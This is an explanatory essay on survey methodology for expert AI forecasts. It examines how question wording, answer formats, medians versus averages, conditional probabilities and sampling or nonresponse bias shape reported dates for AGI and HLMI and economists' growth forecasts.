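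Medians can make this look worse than it is. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 16%, 20% and 30% for 2070, and the same five give 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 30% for 2100. The median falls from 16% to 10%, but only the third expert has contradicted herself. If the same people answer both questions, a falling median shows that at least one of them was inconsistent, but not how many. If different people answer, the median can fall without anyone being inconsistent. Fifty-eight experts answered each growth question, so the same people probably answered both.

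Medians for different events also cannot be safely combined. Superforecasters' medians were 13% for AGI and 3.8% for transformative AI. Dividing the second by the first gives 29%, but this may not be the probability superforecasters would give for explosive growth if AGI arrives. The median superforecaster on one question may not be the median superforecaster on the other, and perhaps no individual holds a view close to 29%.

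Asking for probabilities can reveal contradictions that an agreement scale would miss. An expert who gives the event a 16% chance by 2070 and a 10% chance by 2100 has contradicted herself, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. On an agreement scale, she would presumably disagree both times, and her answers would look consistent.

### Scales of likelihood words

Some surveys ask how likely an event is but offer answers in words rather than numbers, typically from "very unlikely" to "very likely". This solves one problem with agreement scales, because respondents no longer have to guess whether "strongly" refers to the size of an effect or to their own confidence. But they still have to decide how probable "likely" is.

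In experiments that began in the 1980s, the psychologists David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten and their colleagues asked people to translate likelihood words into numbers. Each person's answers were fairly consistent over time, but they differed widely from other people's. People also tended to give the same word a higher number when it described a common event. This makes likelihood words awkward for forecasting AGI, which has never existed and whose starting probability is part of what experts dispute.

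Defining likelihood words in advance does not reliably make people read them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "unlikely" as 33% or less. When Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on ordinary readers, the readers' estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when they could look the definitions up. Printing the numerical range beside the word worked better. An expert survey that did this would come close to asking for a number directly.

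The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in 2025 with a much-cited result: 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. If those respondents used the climate panel's definitions of these terms, and the other 24% all held probabilities above 33%, the group's mean probability could be anywhere from about 8% to 49%. If "unlikely" meant only "less than even odds", the mean could be as high as 62%.

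The AAAI question also concerns a method rather than a date. A researcher who expects a new technique to produce AGI in 2032 could answer "very unlikely", and so could one who thinks AGI will never arrive.

### What economists forecast when they have to give numbers

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists for numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026, around the time of the Clark Center's "AI and Growth" poll. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid economists $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations.

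Participants gave a median forecast for each economic outcome, and also a 10th and a 90th percentile for the most important ones. A forecaster whose 90th percentile for growth is 4% thinks there is a 10% chance that growth will be higher. Participants forecast first for the world as they expected it to turn out, and then for three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of annual US growth, 2025–2029, if it happens |
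|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. There is no scenario below "slow", so a forecaster who expects AI to stall has to put that probability in "slow" too.

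Without any condition, the economists' median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. The answers fit together reasonably well. A forecaster's expected growth should equal

the sum, over the scenarios, of (probability of the scenario) × (expected growth in that scenario).

With the figures in the table, that is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. The match is only a rough check, because medians need not add up in this way. The researchers also contributed to it by looking for contradictory answers and inviting participants to revise them, although the revisions changed the group results only slightly.

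The forecasts show why economists could disagree about the word "substantial". Growth of 2.5% is a tenth of a point above the US average of about 2.4% in 2021–2025. But it is about half a point above eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, which put growth in 2025–2029 between 1.9% and 2.1%. It is also half a point above the economists' own forecast for slow AI progress. Blanchard counted half a point as enough when he voted in the Clark Center's poll, so he could accept or reject the statement depending on the comparison.

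With a full distribution, readers can choose their own definition of faster growth afterwards and estimate its probability, which they can't do from the share of economists who ticked "agree". When the researchers averaged the economists' distributions for 2025–2029, the median was 2.5% and the upper quartile 3.4%. Interpolating between those figures gives a chance of roughly 40% that growth will be at least 2.9%, half a percentage point above the recent average. The chance that it will be at least a full point above the average is about 25%.

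Even assuming rapid AI progress, most economists forecast annual growth far below the 15% threshold for transformative AI. Their median forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.5%, and their median 90th percentile was 7%. The AI experts' figures were 5.3% and 9.3%. The economists mainly reasoned that past technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. Still, an extra percentage point of growth each year would make the US economy about 25% larger by 2050 in their rapid-progress forecast than in their unconditional one.

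The numerical answers on jobs help explain why so few of the Clark Center's panelists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment. The economists in the numerical survey expected unemployment of 5% in 2030. If AI progress is rapid, they expected 6% in both 2030 and 2050. But they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 59.2% with slow progress. The difference between the two scenarios is about ten million people in the US who would no longer be working or looking for work. An economist could expect this and still reject the Clark Center's statement, as Hurst's comment about people leaving the workforce suggests.

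The researchers offered "yes", "no" and "unsure" instead of probabilities when they asked what governments should do. They asked separately what each policy would achieve. Economists thought a federal job guarantee would raise workforce participation more than any of the other five policies, yet only 13.7% wanted one.

The two groups of economists are not interchangeable. The researchers invited members of the Clark Center's US panel, along with Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The other 67 study AI or, more often, growth and technology. They were younger and more likely to be European than the people invited, and only 35% were from North America. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers by experience and continent to compensate, but weighting can't correct for any differences between people who are willing to spend eight hours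 on a survey about AI and people who aren't. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it.

The questions also differ. The Clark Center asked about AI's effect on income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. The numerical survey asked about growth in total US output, from any cause, in two five-year periods. So the comparison shows what kind of belief a vote for "agree" or "uncertain" can reflect, but not what numbers any particular panelist would have given.

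### Where the economists disagree

Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect different things from the same AI. An agreement scale mixes the two. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is about AI, with forecasters broadly sharing the same economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance (a measure of spread) of all the economists' forecasts taken together:

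total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

They then divided each part again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement among them.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Workforce participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
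| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts arises because the typical economist is unsure how fast the economy will grow, even when told how AI turns out. A smaller part comes from disagreement between economists. In the 2030 forecasts, disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about its progress.

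That ratio is less reliable than it looks. The researchers had collected percentiles only for the rapid scenario and for the unconditional forecast, so they merged "slow" and "moderate" and inferred the combined distribution. The inferred distribution was impossible for 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Merging the scenarios also hides a dispute about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. The decomposition counts any effect of this dispute as disagreement within a scenario.

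The effect is probably small, though. The economists' median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from one scenario to the other changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point. Disagreement within scenarios has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Correcting for the merger would make disagreement about AI look several times larger, but still much smaller than disagreement about the economy.

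A harder problem is that the "rapid" scenario covers a wide range of AI capabilities. If one economist imagines AI that has barely overtaken people and another imagines AI far beyond them, their different growth forecasts might count as a dispute about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much, because participants whose written explanations departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The sample may also have missed the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations, who are the most likely to disagree with economists about the technology itself.

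Two other findings are consistent with the decomposition. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability predicted only slightly higher growth than the rest. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than this survey's participants had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were very similar.

However, both groups might have been anchored to past growth. Karger and colleagues displayed it prominently on the screen where participants entered their forecasts, and they suggest this may have kept the forecasts close to historical experience.

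## How numerical questions about AI dates shape their answers

Respondents can also anchor on the numbers in the question. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, it gave half of them probabilities of HLMI and asked for the years, and gave the other half years and asked for the probabilities. The first group put an even chance of HLMI at about 2040, and the second put it at about 2057.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

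Some respondents gave probabilities for dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which Grace and colleagues call the "fixed-years" format. The others were given set probabilities and named the year when each would be reached, in the "fixed-probabilities" format. Either way, respondents gave three points on a curve of probability rising over time, so someone with settled beliefs would give points on the same curve in both formats.

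The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, already show a gap before anyone fits a curve to them.

| What respondents gave | Median answer | Range of the middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
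| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years. Those asked for probabilities typically gave only 30% for 20 years, and reached 50% at 40 years. Answers also differed when the question was about a single job, retail sales. About 85% of those asked for the year when automation would have an even chance chose 2043 or earlier, but half of those asked for the probability of automation by 2043 said 50% or more.

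AI Impacts assigns the question formats at random, so the difference in answers must come from the format, not the respondents. The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

The reason the format matters is less clear. Respondents may take 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the range of reasonable answers and give high probabilities only for the last date. When given only probabilities, they have no such hint and can answer with small numbers of years.

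The formats also differ in how well they suit people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that it never will can give a probability for 40 years from now, but can't truthfully name a date when the chance will reach 90%. Some people evidently wrote down an enormous number, because the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years. Such answers can't explain the gap between the formats, though, because they would make the fixed-probabilities dates later, and those dates are earlier.

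In the preprint of their 2023 results, Grace and colleagues say they don't know which of the two formats is more accurate, so they weight both equally. This gives the published median year of 2047. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later from the same population of researchers.

Most news coverage of these surveys is about how far the date has moved. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds it moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two question formats. A survey organisation that switched formats between rounds could easily produce a bigger shift without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds, so its shift has some other cause. Even the half of the 2023 respondents that gave later dates put an even chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for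 both halves together in 2022.

### How three points per person become one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three points, then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. Averaging the years people gave would let a single huge answer distort the result. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. A probability can't exceed 100%, so no single respondent can distort an average of probabilities that badly.

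Averaging experts' probabilities produces a curve that rises more gradually than a typical expert's. Suppose three experts give an event a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and a 30%, 95% and 99% chance by 2100. The average rises from 35% to about 75%, while the middle expert's probability rises from 10% to 95%. The average is higher for 2050 because one expert thinks the event will probably happen by then, and lower for 2100 because another doubts it will.

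Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked. He prefers the median of the curves to the average, though he says he has very little confidence that it is better. He also pooled the answers on HLMI with those on full automation of labour, giving each question equal weight.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
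| Full automation of labour, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The third row changes the data as well as the method, so the method doesn't account for all of the difference. Adamczewski's recalculation also puts an even chance of full automation at 2110, not the published 2116. Averaging can still make the 80% date much later. The average curve for full automation takes more than eight hundred years to reach 80%, because a minority of respondents' curves stay low for centuries.

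When asked how likely full automation is by 2080 or 2100, respondents split into two groups, one giving probabilities close to zero and the other close to 100%. The median year of 2116 is roughly when the two groups are equal in size, and few individuals believe that full automation has an even chance of arriving around then. Answers on HLMI are also widely spread, but they don't split this way.

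### Why tasks and occupations give such different dates

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, yet in all four rounds of the survey, researchers have dated it more than half a century after HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Gap in years |
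|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The December 2024 figures come from Portfolio (2026), which reports that the researchers are still unsure why the gap is so large. The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance to HLMI by 2027 and to full automation by 2037.

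Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the difference in answers must come from the questions. The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists several possible reasons.

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. If the two questions described the same event and this were the only difference between them, then

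P(event by 2051) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(event by 2051, if no disruption).

Respondents gave full automation about a 20% chance by 2051, but gave HLMI more than a 50% chance by the same year if science continues undisrupted. For possible disruption to explain this gap, AI researchers would have to think a catastrophe is more than 60% likely to interrupt science by then. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole does.

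Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and their answers count against this idea. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. If respondents mainly doubted that robots could do physical work, we would expect more of them to name jobs like plumber and carpenter. AI researchers may have named jobs like their own because they know the difficulties of those jobs best.

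Respondents may also have estimated when employers will actually replace workers, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues thought this was possible after testing the questions on people.

The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just written that machines won't replace judges for 150 years can't give an earlier date for full automation without contradicting herself. The HLMI question doesn't lead people to think about the hardest task in this way.

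Some other forecasts in the survey suggest that people don't take "every task" literally. In 2023, the combined forecast put an even chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. It put an even chance of HLMI 24 years away, even though human workers presumably do solve such problems, if rarely. The difference is small and different people answered the two questions, so this is weak evidence. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents about full automation without the list of occupations.

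A less direct method gives a date close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years. This suggests that researchers don't reason about full automation by extending the progress they have seen. It doesn't prove that the HLMI date is right, because reaching human level in one field is easier than reaching it in all of them.

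Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Sarma and colleagues mention the gap between the two dates, but they define HLMI as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to meet than the 2023 survey's.

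Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate, so that nobody can pick the result that suits them. He would report a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single median year. One could object that this estimate answers a question nobody was asked. He replies that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, and that a consistent objector would have to keep those separate too. That is fair, but those two formats at least ask about the same event in the same words. For tasks and occupations, it is safer to report the results separately.

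### The panel's AGI question and its conditional median

In the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Then they assumed that this would happen and forecast the year. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that

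- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Human performance in 2025 is the standard. The first condition is demanding, because a single occupation in which AI lags behind would rule out AGI. The second is generous, because a system that costs $400,000 a year would still count if it could replace a $100,000 accountant. HLMI has to be cheaper than people and includes physical work, so the dates for HLMI and for this kind of AGI are not comparable.

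A footnote in the Institute's own summary describes a different event, in which AI beats the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks. This version sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require success in every occupation or set a limit on cost.

Panelists also had to predict what their colleagues would say. A panelist might expect AI to meet the definition in 2045 but expect the panel to argue about it until 2052. For dates late in the century, most of those colleagues are now children or not yet born.

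The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming that they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast. A reader could easily conclude that the typical expert gives AGI an even chance by 2050, but that would be wrong. The 50% applies only if AGI arrives this century, and experts think there is a 20% chance that it won't. The overall probability is

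P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, if before 2100).

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability rises from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065. If it rises at a steady rate, it reaches 50% halfway through those fifteen years, in about 2057. If arrival is more likely in the early 2050s than in the early 2060s, it reaches 50% a little earlier.

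The correction grows quickly as the probability of AGI before 2100 falls. An expert with the same conditional dates who is 95% sure of AGI before 2100 has an overall median of about 2051 or 2052. One who gives it only a 45% chance has no overall median this century, even though her conditional median is still 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and had a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

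These overall figures are approximate because each is the product of two medians. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, an 80% and a 50% chance of arriving before 2100. If their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 80% and 50%, respectively, their overall probabilities are 28.5%, 64% and 25%, with a median of 28.5%. If the conditional probabilities are instead 50%, 80% and 30%, the overall probabilities are 47.5%, 64% and 15%, with a median of 47.5%. Multiplying the separate medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40% in both cases.

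People who think AGI is likely this century probably also expect it sooner, which is closer to the second case. If so, the median expert's overall probability for 2050 may be somewhat above 40%. The Institute could settle this by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

### How big AI's impact will be on a ten-level scale

The same wave repeated a question that fixes the date and varies the size of the effect. Panelists divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale according to where they thought AI would stand in 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technologies of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

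On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters' averages were 34%, 23% and 8.5%. This format avoids the ambiguity of "substantial", because an economist who expects AI to matter as much as electricity and one who expects it to matter as much as the credit card put their probability on different levels. But readers who want a probability of transformative AI have to decide which level matches the Industrial Revolution. The experts' probability for 2040 is 70% if it is level 8 and 35% if it is level 9.

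The Institute had first asked this question in the summer of 2025. To measure the change over nine months, it looked only at people who answered both times and worked out each person's expected level:

expected level = the sum, over all levels, of (level × probability of that level).

| | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
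| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The average rose only slightly, but some individual answers changed more, in both directions. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Some must have had reasons for changing their answers, but falls of that size during a period of rapid AI progress suggest that many people don't have a stable number in mind.

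The Institute also reports the level each person considered most likely, and by this measure the change looks larger. The share of experts whose top choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common top choice moved up from the decade to the century. But a shift of one percentage point can change a person's top choice, for example from 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 to 33% and 34%.

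An expected level also treats the steps between levels as equal. On an earthquake scale, each step means ten times the ground motion. If Silver's levels worked like that, the 11% chance of level 10 would make up about 80% of the expected impact, and raising that chance to 12% would add more than level 7's entire contribution. Nobody can measure a technology's impact this precisely, so the averages are best for showing direction.

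The averages don't show whether each expert is unsure or whether confident experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate that individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the variation across the panel's questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

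### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

In 2025 the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The Institute first announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

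The panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. After a critic objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The share of experts expected to call progress rapid can differ widely from the probability that a majority will. One expert may be sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. Another may see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody calls them rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average, but the first gives a rapid majority no chance and the second gives it 23%. In general, an expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of a rapid majority from zero to almost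 46%, because half the votes in 46% of possible futures would already average 23% overall.

There is a good reason to ask such an odd question. No statistical office will announce in 2030 whether AI progress was rapid, so the forecasts can't be scored without an agreed judge. The panel's own vote provides one. The expected share is also the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario, though this is not the probability that the original announcement gave.

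The AGI question also uses the panel as a judge, but it is about the chance that a majority will agree, so its 80% is the probability of a definite event. The scenario question could have been worded the same way.

Both questions assume that experts can predict one another's judgements. Grace and colleagues report that when AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% of those who answered said "a lot". Yet the middle 70% of answers about when there would be an even chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. These answers cast some doubt on the assumption, though experts may do better at predicting how colleagues will describe AI that already exists.

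The critic also objected that the panel, like the survey of economists, had no option below "slow" for people who expect AI to stall. The choice of options may influence even people whose views fit one of them. If the most pessimistic option includes a good deal of progress, a sceptic may infer that her own view is eccentric and choose a more moderate answer.

Panelists had to predict which scenario would be the *closest* match, and "slow" is the closest match to a stall in AI progress. Read this way, the three options cover every possible future, and the 28% for "slow" includes the chance that AI barely improves. Sceptics therefore had an option to assign their probability to, but the choice of options may still have affected their answers.

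To show that presentation matters, the critic cited a survey on extinction risk that the Institute itself published in 2023. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When the Institute showed people the odds of some very unlikely events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

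Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who had months to think about it, gave a median of about 1%, far closer to the 5% than to the second answer, so the second answer shouldn't be treated as a correction of the first. People who rarely think about extinction may have no definite probability in mind, so they take their cue from the scale, tending to give whole numbers when asked for a percentage and tiny odds when shown a list of them. The two versions of the question differed in both the examples and the form of the answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the examples alone affected the answers.

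The three scenarios can't produce nearly as large an effect, because the panel's answers were far from zero, but they could plausibly shift answers by a few percentage points. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among categories drift towards giving each category an equal share. Suppose an expert believes the rapid scenario deserves 15%, but her answer is 60% her own belief and 40% an even split. With three options, she will write down about 22%. If the Institute added a fourth option for a stall, she would write down 19%, although the new option has nothing to do with rapid progress.

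## What a small panel can represent, and how its answers are combined

Even if a question is perfectly worded, the people who answer it may not resemble those who weren't asked. A panel can mislead because its members are unusual by chance, because the organisers mostly attracted people with one view, or because experts of every view have made the same mistake. Making the panel larger reliably reduces only the error due to chance.

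### Sampling error

Suppose the Clark Center had chosen its 45 US panelists by lottery from a large population of economists, and 46% of them agreed with a statement. With *p* for the share agreeing and *n* for the number of panelists, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percentage points either way. If the Center held the lottery many times and worked out the margin each time, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the population's true share. This one runs from 31% to 61%, so a reader couldn't tell whether most economists agree.

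But the Center chose senior professors at elite universities rather than drawing economists at random, and it is unclear which larger group they are meant to represent. If they represent all US economists, the margin of error is too small, because it ignores any differences between elite professors and the rest. It is too large if they represent only senior professors at those few universities, because the panel may include a good share of them. For example, a random sample of 45 from 90 eligible professors would have a margin of about 10 points, and if only 45 were eligible, the panel would include all of them and have no sampling error.

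The margin is still useful for showing how easily a percentage from 45 people can change. Each vote is worth 2.2 percentage points if all votes count equally. The Clark Center's US and European results on AI and growth were two points apart, a difference of about one vote, so they are not evidence that economists on the two continents disagree.

Small samples do better when the question is only roughly where opinion lies. Suppose someone picks five experts at random and asks each for the year in which AGI will have an even chance of having arrived. Half of the population would give a year later than the population's median answer, so each expert has a 1/2 chance of doing so. The range from the lowest to the highest of the five answers misses the median only if all five are above it or all five are below it. The probability that the range covers the median is therefore

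1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 93.75%.

The chance that the range of a panel's answers contains the median opinion of the field is 75% for three experts and over 99% for eight. This holds for any distribution of opinions, provided that the experts are a random sample of the field and answer independently. But the range may be too wide to be much use. AI Impacts' respondents differed so widely about HLMI that five researchers could easily be decades apart. Even if the range contains the median opinion, AGI may arrive outside it.

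Readers of a large survey can make the opposite mistake and take a precise average for agreement among respondents. Grace and colleagues plotted the average HLMI forecast with a 95% confidence band, which was narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents. They warn that the narrower band does not mean researchers had come to agree, and individual forecasts remained far apart.

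### Who replies

AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses to its December 2024 survey, so the margin of error on a percentage of all respondents is about 2.5 points. Selection is a much bigger concern. Portfolio reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, before removing people who should not have been on the list.

Of the researchers who answered a question about catastrophic outcomes, 51% gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The share among all invited researchers would be about 5% if everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, and about 95% if they would all have given at least 10%. Both extremes are implausible, but the replies alone can't rule them out. A narrower range requires assuming that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

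A low response rate doesn't itself make a result wrong. When researchers report an average, the error from missing replies is

(share who did not reply) × (average among those who replied − average among those who did not).

With a 10% response rate, a five-year difference between the average forecasts of respondents and nonrespondents would put the survey's average four and a half years off the average for everyone invited, but there would be no such error if the two groups' averages were the same.

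In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of only about 10% when researchers invite more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents from the latter group expected HLMI earlier than others, so a shortage of them would make the survey's estimated date later.

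Another check looked at whether people worried about AI were more likely to respond. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence against that particular bias, but it can't show whether researchers who find such questions silly ignored the invitation while colleagues with the same background answered. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10% of those who didn't reply.

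### Who gets an invitation

According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers think their 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues from which AI Impacts collects names. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since the missing people were never on the list.

Their absence probably makes the dates later. Portfolio also notes that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, and the companies' researchers may share some of their bosses' optimism. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the survey. To describe opinion among AI researchers, AI Impacts would need company staff only in proportion to their numbers, and a small group can't move the median of a large field much. To forecast AI,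 it might give them more weight because they have worked with models that outsiders haven't seen, although their salaries, shares and reputations also depend on rapid progress.

An older survey shows how a headline result can depend on both who was invited and who replied. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

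| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" long-run impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | About 549 | 170 | 2040 | 18% |

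The AGI conferences supplied a fifth of the invitations but 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom link the different response rates to their having organised or hosted the conferences, so those attendees knew who was asking. The published median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, and every other group's median was at least eight years later. Weighting each group's average by its share of invitations would lower the 18% for an extremely bad impact to about 12%. That figure still rests on the assumption that the 224 Greek members who didn't reply agreed with the 26 who did.

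Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tested the effect of the conference more formally. They approached random attendees of two general conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and of a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI) in the summer of 2018. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey. One question asked when a single, broadly capable system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people were then paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, which is now mainly of historical interest.

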